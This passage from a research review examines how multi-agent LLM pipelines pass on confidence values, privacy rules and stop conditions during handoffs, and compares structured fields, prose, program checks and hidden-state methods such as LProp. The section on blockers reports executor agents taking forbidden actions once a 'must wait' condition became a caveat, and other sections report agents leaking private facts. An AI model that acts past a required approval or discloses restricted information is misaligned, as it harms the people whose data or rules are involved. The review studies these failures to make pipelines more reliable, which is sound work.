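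The averages understate how well the schema did, because most of its lost points were for paraphrasing. With DeepSeek-R1-32B, the schema weakened or dropped 8 per cent of markers, compared with 21 per cent for the open summary and 1 per cent for the template. With Qwen3-32B, though, the schema weakened or dropped 7 per cent and the open summary 1 per cent. Each percentage rests on 72 markers, so differences of a few points could be chance.

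The schema did better when Wang and colleagues repeated the test on longer material, 493 recorded agent runs from PrivacyLens, an existing dataset in which each case has one rule about who may receive a piece of information. The template scored 0.79, the schema 0.73, the summary with an instruction 0.67, the open summary 0.47 and the short summary 0.28. The template again beat the schema, and its handoffs were only half as long.

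Giving caveats a place of their own seems to help, at least when a summary would otherwise drop them, but typed fields showed no advantage over plain headings. The PrivacyLens cases contain no hedges, so this comparison provides little evidence about expressions of doubt in particular.

Hedges did badly when space was short. Wang and colleagues had the models summarise each transcript in one sentence of at most 25 words:

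| What the summary had to keep | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Task facts | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Restrictions on who may know | 0.806 | 0.815 |
| Bans on a disclosure | 0.865 | 0.675 |
| Hedges | 0.482 | 0.375 |
| Notes that information was private | 0.285 | 0.075 |

A summary of A's report under this limit would very likely keep "60 °C" and might well lose "probably". But all these summaries were prose, so the test doesn't show that a confidence field would do better under the same limit. The hedge scores also come from only 14 hedges.

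Labelling the markers as important didn't reliably protect them. When the researchers changed the markers' label from "context" to "instructions" without changing the content, average scores rose or fell by at most 0.07.

Wang and colleagues also followed 12 of the scenarios through three handoffs in which each agent saw only the previous agent's message. When agents received the full message, marker scores fell modestly, possibly by chance. When agents recalled only part of it from memory, scores fell by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-32B between the first and third handoffs. All the chains started from a short summary, so the study doesn't compare formats over several handoffs, but it suggests that partial retrieval is a greater danger than the number of handoffs. If a memory system stores "60 °C" and "0.8" as separate entries, C may retrieve one without the other.

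The number of private facts disclosed didn't rise steadily over the three handoffs, because later agents sometimes dropped a private fact along with the rule that protected it. A developer who looked only at the final output could wrongly conclude that the agents had handled the rules well.

### What receivers do with correct and incorrect labels

Wang and colleagues tested the receiver separately by giving it labels of known quality. In 12 scenarios, they attached to every fact a list of the audiences allowed to see it, taken from human annotations rather than a model's summary. They told the receiving agent to mention a fact only if the audience for its message was on the list. Each scenario came with four requests, for 48 trials per model. They then introduced errors into the lists.

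| What the agent received with the private fact | Leaks, GPT-5-mini | Leaks, DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct list | 0/48 | 0/48 |
| List with 5% wrong labels | 2/48 | 3/48 |
| List with 10% wrong labels | 4/48 | 4/48 |
| List with 20% wrong labels | 9/48 | 9/48 |
| List with 30% wrong labels | 11/48 | 15/48 |
| List under a misspelled field name | 23/48 | 18/48 |
| Inverted labels | 44/48 | 38/48 |
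| No marker | 43/48 | 39/48 |
| Explicit restriction in prose | 0/48 | 1/48 |

When the labels were inverted, the field was still present and readable, but the agents leaked about as often as with no marker. Wrong labels also made agents withhold facts they should have passed on. At a label error rate of 30 per cent, the task success rate fell from 100 per cent to 91 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 87 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

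An explicit restriction in prose worked about as well as the correct typed list, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that lists are better. Vague prose was the problem. In another test, the two models leaked a fact in 35 and 24 of 48 trials when the handoff contained a phrase such as "use discretion". They leaked it in six and five trials when the handoff contained a request to consider not disclosing it, and in two each when it contained a statement that the fact was confidential.

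The correct lists show the best that fields can do, since in practice a model has to fill them in. When models wrote the handoffs, a schema designed to protect privacy led to 11 leaks in 48 trials with GPT-5-mini and six with DeepSeek-R1-32B. Open summaries led to eight leaks with GPT-5-mini and nine with DeepSeek-R1-32B, so neither format was clearly safer.

All these tests measure privacy leaks, so applying them to confidence fields is an inference. A disclosure rule specifies what an agent must not write, whereas a confidence of 0.8 leaves the agent to decide what to do. Fan and colleagues' test gives the inference some support, since random confidence values lowered the receiver's accuracy. An agent with no training or instructions for using a bare 0.8 may also treat it like "use discretion". A rule such as "reread the source if confidence is below 0.9" would specify what the agent should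 do with the number.

### Blockers that turn into advice

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* tests more directly whether a receiving agent acts on the information it inherits. Its tasks are invented office requests, each with an unmet condition called a blocker. In one, someone wants to send out a summary of a vendor's security controls, and a reviewing agent notices that the required security review hasn't approved it. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent asks to send the summary.

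In the study, a blocker has four fields: the instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person or body that can resolve it, and a permitted alternative. A reviewer with all the information identifies the blocker, a model writes a handoff, and an executor chooses an action from the handoff without seeing the policy. The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The reviewer identified the blocker in every episode, so any failure arose after that step.

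| How the blocker reached the executor | Weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Compression that preserves the schema | 27.8% | 0% |
| Multihop compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Each of the three rows covers 72 episodes. Multihop compression lost the instruction to stop in 86 per cent of handoffs and the responsible authority in 89 per cent. Schema-preserving compression lost them in 10 and 22 per cent respectively. This is the strongest evidence here that a structure can preserve information when a model rewrites it.

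The schema may account for only part of the gap, because the paper's compression procedures also vary the number of stages and the framing. The measure of weakening also counts missing fields, which favours a format designed to keep them. In the "multihop" handoffs, one model wrote all the stages and the final handoff in a single response, so errors couldn't build up across separate calls or agents. A smaller test in two agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, gave a similar result. Multihop compression weakened the blocker in all 16 episodes, while schema-preserving compression weakened it in three of 16.

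The researchers then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by inserting some or all of the four fields, and ran each one through two versions of the executor.

| Fields inserted | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the instruction to stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the unmet condition | 90.6% | 0% |
| All except the responsible authority | 92.2% | 0% |
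| All except the permitted alternative | 91.4% | 0% |

Whenever the researchers inserted the permitted alternative, they also replaced the handoff's recommended action, so the executor received better advice as well as the missing facts. The better advice can't fully explain the repair's effect, though, because forbidden actions also fell to zero when the researchers left out the alternative and kept the old recommendation.

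A related test inserted each field on its own. The instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, but the unmet condition reduced them only to 73.4 per cent. Executors that were told approval was missing, but not that they had to wait for it, usually went ahead.

This was partly because of the executor's instructions, which were to treat the handoff as authoritative, to take a safe alternative if it contained an explicit blocker, and to treat caveats as non-blocking. An executor that continued when a blocker had been reworded as a caveat was therefore following its instructions. A more cautious executor would probably have made fewer mistakes. When the researchers kept the damaged handoffs but told the executor to check for visible authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent.

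The tag "reported by a source" is like the unmet condition. C learns from it that the rating comes from a document, but has to decide whether that matters. "Don't order until someone has reread the certificate" is like the instruction to stop. A developer can put such an instruction in the message or in C's standing instructions. If it is only in C's standing instructions, another agent that later reads the same damaged message won't have it.

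### Fields that a program can check

A program can act on structured fields without interpreting any language, which is one clear advantage they have over prose. For example, it could block every order that rests on a claim with confidence below 0.9, but it couldn't reliably filter on "probably" unless a model interpreted the word first.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared fields with and without such a program in *Signed but Not Safe*. In each task, a lead agent read a request with two mandatory requirements and wrote a handoff. Two agents then proposed values for different settings, and a last agent made the final decision. In one version, the lead agent had to quote each requirement from the request and also write it as a formal condition. A program discarded any quotation that wasn't in the request and checked the final decision against the conditions. If the decision failed, the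 last agent had one chance to correct it, and the program blocked the decision if it failed again. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 48 tasks in which nobody tampered with the messages.

| Handoff | Broke a requirement | Met both requirements | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| JSON | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Quoted requirements and a program's check | 14.6% | 47.9% | 37.5% |

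With free text, 30 decisions broke a requirement, and JSON alone prevented only three of them. When another model first shortened the handoff to at most 120 words, the share of decisions that broke a requirement rose to 75.0 per cent with free text but stayed at 56.2 per cent with JSON.

The program's check prevented far more bad decisions, mostly by blocking them, since the share of good decisions hardly rose. The remaining bad decisions occurred because the lead agent extracted only about 85 per cent of the requirements correctly. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct requirements, no decision violated any of them.

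For two other models, the check didn't help in this setting. With gpt-oss-20b, one of 36 decisions broke a requirement when the model used plain JSON, and four did when it used a checked list. With gemma-4-12b, three did with plain JSON and six with a checked list. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show that a model that handles plain JSON well may gain nothing from having to write formal conditions. A confidence field is easier to fill in than a formal condition, but a program that enforces a threshold on it still depends on A's number being right.

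### The case for prose

Prose can give reasons and qualifications that a fixed set of values can't. A could write, "The certificate gives 60 °C, but the first digit is blurred and could be an 8." C would learn why the rating is in doubt, what the alternative is and how to settle it. If the site needs a pump rated for at least 50 °C, C could also see that the blur doesn't matter, because either reading is high enough. With only a confidence of 0.8 and the tag "reported by a source", C would reread the certificate unnecessarily.

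Prose also did well in these experiments when the writer had clear instructions. With Zeng's small model, instructed prose kept slightly more facts than JSON. On BOUND-HANDOFF's own transcripts, instructed prose kept more markers than the schema with all three models. But an agent has to rewrite the qualification at every handoff, and a summary can drop it without leaving an obvious gap.

In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models rewrote texts repeatedly, and about two-thirds of the tracked details were lost within 20 rewrites. Places and organisations tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and qualifiers soon disappeared. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes how repeated paraphrasing can gradually weaken expressions of uncertainty, even though the outputs stay close in meaning to the source on average. An automatic comparison of overall meaning could therefore fail to detect that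 a message has lost its hedge.

Asking for categories of evidence in a note doesn't necessarily help either. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, eight agents in a row tried to work out the hidden rules of small games, each leaving a short note for the next. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average score out of five on the ten games in which handoffs lowered its score the most.

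| Length limit | Extra request to the writer | Score with the request | Score with a plain note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 characters | List what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| 600 characters | List what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| 1,500 characters | Mark what was verified and record what remains unexplained | 3.49 | 3.83 |

The plain note did at least as well at every length. When the writer could read the full record of earlier games, a plain note of 300 characters scored 3.47. These agents had to discover the rules, which is harder than passing on a known doubt about a certificate. But the result suggests that evidence labels take up space and can't make up for evidence the writer never saw.

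A developer can combine the two formats. A's message could have one field for the confidence, one for the tag and one for a sentence of explanation, and a program could copy all three to C. The explanation would then have the same protection from rewriting as the number. C would have more to read, and in a long pipeline the program would need a way to select which records to send. None of these experiments tested this combination.

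### The missing comparison

Searches of the preprint literature found no experiment that sends the same doubt through several handoffs, once as a number in a field and once as a hedge in prose. Zeng's study tests several formats over six handoffs, but only with plain facts. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) has models express doubt both as a score in JSON and as a hedge, but only in answers to single questions. Ao and colleagues compared probabilities with prose over three stages, but their two relays differed in more than the format.

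A direct test would use claims whose truth the researchers know and for which the first agent, A, has calibrated confidence. A would express its confidence in each claim as a number in a field and as a hedge in a sentence, and the researchers would first check that readers take the two to mean roughly the same probability. Each version would then go through the pipeline twice, once with a program copying it unchanged and once with every agent rewriting it. Without both runs, an advantage for fields might come only from the copying, which would preserve a sentence just as well.

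The researchers would check whether the doubt was still there, use the Brier score to measure how well it matched the truth, and count how often C reread the doubtful sources. A numeric field might well survive better than a hedge, since hedges scored below 0.5 in 25-word summaries that kept nearly all the task facts. But a summarising agent could also treat "confidence: 0.8" as a side remark and drop it like any other caveat.

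## Whether a number or a tag carries enough information

An agent can receive a confidence value unchanged and still be unsure what to do next. Suppose agent B receives two reports, each giving a pump's rating as 60 °C with confidence 0.6 and the tag "reported by a source". The first comes from a blurred scan in which the rating's first digit could be a 6 or an 8. The second comes from two sharp certificates for the same pump, one giving 60 °C and the other 80 °C.

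For the first pump, B should order a sharper copy. For the second, B should ask the maker which certificate is current. A sharper copy would be useless there and could even do harm, because if B rereads only the certificate that gives 60 °C, it will find a clear figure and may conclude that it has settled the doubt.

The value of knowing the reason depends on the cost of trying the wrong remedy. Suppose blur and conflicting certificates are equally common, a new scan costs €20 and resolves only blur, and asking the maker costs €100 and resolves either problem. Without the reason, B's cheapest way to resolve every case is to order a scan first and ask the maker if the doubt remains, which costs 20 + 0.5 × 100 = €70 on average. With the reason, the average is €60. The difference is only €10 if B notices when a scan hasn't resolved the doubt. If B instead accepts the clear figure, it will use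 a wrong rating for two in five of the pumps with conflicting certificates.

Shi and colleagues argue that any single score merges doubts that call for different responses, such as an ambiguous request, thin search results or contradictory evidence. In one of their examples, an agent must say which is older, the university that F. Scott Fitzgerald attended or the one where Tim Berners-Lee studied. The agent may be unsure whether to compare Princeton with the University of Oxford or with Berners-Lee's college there. Given only a low score, the next agent might look up the founding dates again when it should ask what the question means.

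### Asking the user or checking the facts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, turn one such distinction into a calculation. Their agent guesses several possible meanings of the user's request. For each meaning, it estimates how probable each next action is. It then splits its total uncertainty, measured as entropy, into two parts:

total = disagreement between meanings + average uncertainty within a meaning

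For example, suppose an agent is evenly split between ordering pump X and pump Y, so it has one bit of uncertainty. If the request has two equally plausible meanings, and each clearly points to a different pump, all the uncertainty comes from not knowing which meaning the buyer intended, and the agent should ask the buyer. If the agent would remain evenly split under either meaning, knowing the intended meaning wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, and the agent should look for more facts, even though the total is still one bit.

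The method, PROUR, asks the user a question when the first part exceeds a threshold, checks the facts when only the second part does, and otherwise acts. It asks first because the facts worth checking may depend on what the user wants.

Li and colleagues also classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The missing information was about the outside world in 89.1 per cent of these steps and about the user's wishes in 10.9 per cent. An agent that always checked the facts would therefore go to the right source about nine times in ten, though it would still have to decide which fact to check.

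With agents based on Qwen3-8B, PROUR completed 28.2 per cent of tasks, 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took about two fewer steps per task. Knowing the kind of doubt may account for only part of this gain, since Li and colleagues also trained a model to write the questions. The test involved one agent's doubts about its own next step. In a handoff, agent A would have to send both values for agent B to make the same choice.

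### Three kinds of richer message

A could send more than a number in several ways. The table uses the pump with two certificates.

| Message | Example | What B gains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives with probabilities | 60 °C: 0.6; 80 °C: 0.4 | The other possible values | A must estimate every probability |
| Unresolved assumptions | "Two certificates disagree. I assume the later one applies." | The reason for the doubt and a way to settle it | B must interpret the text, and a program can't apply a threshold to it |
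| Internal model state | Several hundred numbers from A's computation | Possibly doubts that A wouldn't put into words | People can't read it, and many models don't expose it |

The list of alternatives would be the same for the blurred scan, so it doesn't help B choose a remedy, but B can revise it. If A lists 60 °C at 0.6, 80 °C at 0.3 and 90 °C at 0.1, and B learns that the maker never sold an 80 °C version, the probability of 60 °C rises to 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. With only the 0.6, B wouldn't know how much of the remaining 0.4 A had assigned to 80 °C.

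According to Xia and colleagues, simple scores pass easily between components but carry little information about scope or conditions. Richer messages keep that information but are harder to put into a form the next component can act on. Software with one slot for confidence would have to discard A's list or reduce it to a number.

### Sending part of the model's internal state

Shi and colleagues propose the third kind of message. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, for each token at each layer. These numbers can reflect alternatives that the model's final words leave out. The researchers use "latent uncertainty" for the part of this information that helps a receiver decide whether to trust a result, check it or try again. They describe three ways to send it:

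- A small program called a probe converts the hidden state to a risk score. This is easy to use, but the result is a single number again.
- A trained component converts the state to a few soft-prompt vectors, which are lists of numbers that enter B's model alongside the words of its prompt.
- The system gives B part of A's state directly, for example the stored intermediate results that A's model keeps for text it has already read.

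In their main experiment, a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question from HotpotQA 20 times. Each time, it wrote a search query, read the web results and gave an answer. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and counted the model as uncertain about a question if its answers fell into many groups. HotpotQA's difficulty labels did not predict the model's uncertainty. It was highly uncertain on 78 per cent of the easy questions, 82 per cent of the medium ones and 77 per cent of the hard ones.

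A second program then had to predict whether the first model had been uncertain, using one of four messages.

| Message | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The hidden state was clearly the most informative message in this test. The accuracy figures for the other three are less impressive than they look, because 79 per cent of the 600 questions with difficulty labels counted as highly uncertain. If the predictor faced a similar mix, it could have reached about 79 per cent accuracy by calling every question highly uncertain.

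However, the experiment doesn't show that a single number carries too little information. The researchers defined "uncertain" by applying a threshold to one number, the entropy of the 20 answers. If A had sent that entropy, the predictor would have had an AUROC of 1. The predictor that reads the hidden state also produces one score per question, so A could run it and send the score, which would have the same AUROC of 0.874. The result is therefore a good reason to compute the number from internal states, much as MASCAL reads its confidence from token scores, but not a reason to send the states.

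The target also measured the sender's uncertainty rather than its accuracy, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times counted as certain.

Shi and colleagues also found that every receiving model was less overconfident when it received an uncertainty signal. This supports sending some kind of signal, but it doesn't favour internal states over a number. Overconfidence would also fall if a receiver simply lowered all its estimates, whether or not it could tell good claims from bad ones. A better test would count how often the receiver takes the right action. The researchers recommend measures of this kind, such as how often a retry succeeds and how often a receiver accepts a wrong result.

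### Revising an inherited belief

*LProp*, published in November 2026 by largely the same group, covers what a receiver does with internal states when new evidence arrives. It starts from the problem that if agents describe every open assumption in words, the description grows at each handoff and every later agent has to reread it. A score is short, but it leaves out the alternatives that a later agent would need to change the answer.

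LProp therefore sends a fixed-size record. For each candidate answer, the record contains the answer itself, its probability and a short list of numbers, usually 64, compressed from the hidden state. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probabilities:

new weight = [(1 − α) × inherited probability + α × probability from the new evidence] × e^ρ

The program then scales the weights to sum to 1. Here α is the new evidence's share of influence, and ρ is an adjustment that the network calculates for each candidate from that candidate's numbers and the new evidence.

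Suppose B inherits probabilities of 0.6 for 60 °C and 0.4 for 80 °C, and a new document alone supports 0.2 and 0.8. With α at 0.5, the mixture is 0.4 and 0.6. If the network then sets ρ to 0 for 60 °C and 0.5 for 80 °C, the final probabilities are 0.29 and 0.71. The internal state affects the result through ρ and, in some versions, also through α. In the yes/no tests, α was 0, so only the ρ adjustments changed the probabilities.

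In the experiments, a source model saw private evidence and made the record. A receiver, which never saw that evidence, combined the record with evidence that arrived later. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the source read the first third of a passage and the receiver read the rest.

One recorded case shows the benefit of keeping alternatives. On a statistics question, the source gave 0.92 to answer D and 0.05 to the correct answer, B. B rose to 0.77 after the receiver read another model's derivation, and to 0.87 after a check of that derivation. The researchers picked this case afterwards as an illustration. LProp can recover the correct answer only if it is on the source's list, because LProp never adds candidates.

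They compared LProp with four other methods, using Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four question sets. LProp had the best answers, the highest AUROC and the lowest token use in all eight combinations. The most relevant competitor is AUQ, which keeps stated confidence and written explanations in memory and makes the model reconsider when confidence is low. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Question set | Answer score, AUQ | Answer score, LProp | AUROC, AUQ | AUROC, LProp | Tokens, AUQ | Tokens, LProp |
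|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 74.8% | 83.1% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 4,733 | 578 |
| StrategyQA | 67.5% | 72.5% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 15,833 | 1,931 |
| MMLU mathematics | 89.2% | 89.5% | 0.67 | 0.81 | 10,855 | 8,977 |
| HotpotQA | 51.3% | 52.5% | 0.59 | 0.75 | 13,919 | 8,260 |

The answer score is the percentage correct, except on HotpotQA, where partly matching answers earn partial credit. On the last two sets, the differences in answer score are well within the margin of error. LProp's advantage in AUROC is more consistent, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of internal states, because LProp's network trained on 512 to 4,096 labelled questions for each set, while AUQ relies on text the model writes. The token counts leave out training, and the researchers warn that fewer tokens don't mean proportionally less time or memory.

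### Objections to sending internal states

People can't audit a list of 64 numbers the way they can audit a sentence. Shi and colleagues accept this and suggest adding a readable summary when a person needs to inspect the message. But the person still wouldn't know whether the summary matches the numbers that B acted on, or whether those numbers reveal private evidence. A corrupted message could also do damage without anyone noticing. When the LProp researchers replaced the internal states with random numbers, the receiver answered 1,518 of 2,306 questions correctly, fewer than the 1,548 the source had answered correctly before any new evidence arrived.

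Internal states also may not transfer between models. LProp's compression and trained network are fitted to one model's hidden states, so a developer who changes the model may have to train them again. Every LProp experiment used the same model as source and receiver, so none tested a pipeline in which A and B use different models. A sentence or a probability can be passed between different models, although they may use the same probability differently.

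Like MASCAL, LProp is mainly an option for open-weight models, because it needs the model's hidden states and its scores for candidate answers. The largest model in these experiments had eight billion parameters. The researchers expect larger models to benefit too, but they didn't test any.

Shi and colleagues reply that they don't want to replace scores and explanations, which they consider useful when a risk is simple or easy to put into words. They recommend internal states for doubts that are hard to recover from the output alone. The disagreement is therefore partly about how common such doubts are, which neither paper measures. Both pump reports at 0.6 are easy cases, since a few words are enough to tell B what to do.

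### A number with a short reason

A could write "60 °C, confidence 0.6, two certificates disagree". This works with any model, and a person can read it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt format like this. At each step, the agent gives one number for how much the user's request leaves open and another for its own confidence, and explains each in writing. The two numbers separate doubts about the request from other doubts, and the explanations can give the details.

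The best evidence on how such a message compares with internal states comes from a controlled test in *LProp*, which varied what the receiver got from the source and kept the questions, candidate answers and later evidence the same. The table shows how many final answers were correct with Qwen3-8B. The two probability-only versions used different receiving networks.

| What the receiver got | BoolQ | StrategyQA | MMLU mathematics | HotpotQA | Total |
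|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only, first network | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 | 1,625 |
| Probabilities only, second network | 819 | 334 | 276 | 247 | 1,676 |
| Text summary of up to 128 tokens | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 | 1,716 |
| Probabilities and internal states | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 | 1,751 |
| Number of questions | 1,000 | 480 | 314 | 512 | 2,306 |

A short text summary captured more than half of the benefit of internal states. Internal states added 126 correct answers to the first network's total, and the summary added 91, or 72 per cent as many. The summary achieved 53 per cent of the gain when measured against the second network. Internal states did better on all four sets, but by only 15, 9, 2 and 9 answers, or 1.5 percentage points overall.

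The version with a text summary may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers list the probability-only versions, but not this one, among those they retrained for their particular message. The summary also described the source's evidence rather than the reason for its doubt, so the comparison doesn't quite test a number given with a reason.

Shi and colleagues found more mixed results. Replacing the score with a description of the doubt closed 57 per cent of the gap in AUROC between the score and the hidden state, but only 20 per cent of the gap in accuracy. They didn't test a score and a description together, though the combination might have done better than either alone.

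A written reason can also be wrong. A model may give the blur as its reason when its answer depends on an assumption it didn't mention. B would then choose the wrong remedy more confidently than if it had only the number. Shi and colleagues note that verbal explanations depend on phrasing and may be poorly calibrated. B can at least check a reason such as "two certificates disagree" by opening both certificates.

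The extra text need not add many tokens either, because A can leave out the reason when it has no real doubt. In the earlier batch of ten certificates, only the four blurred scans would need one. Writing and reading a 128-token summary takes about 256 tokens, which is large compared with the 578 that LProp used per question on BoolQ but small compared with the 8,260 it used on HotpotQA. A reason as short as the one about the two certificates would take far fewer.
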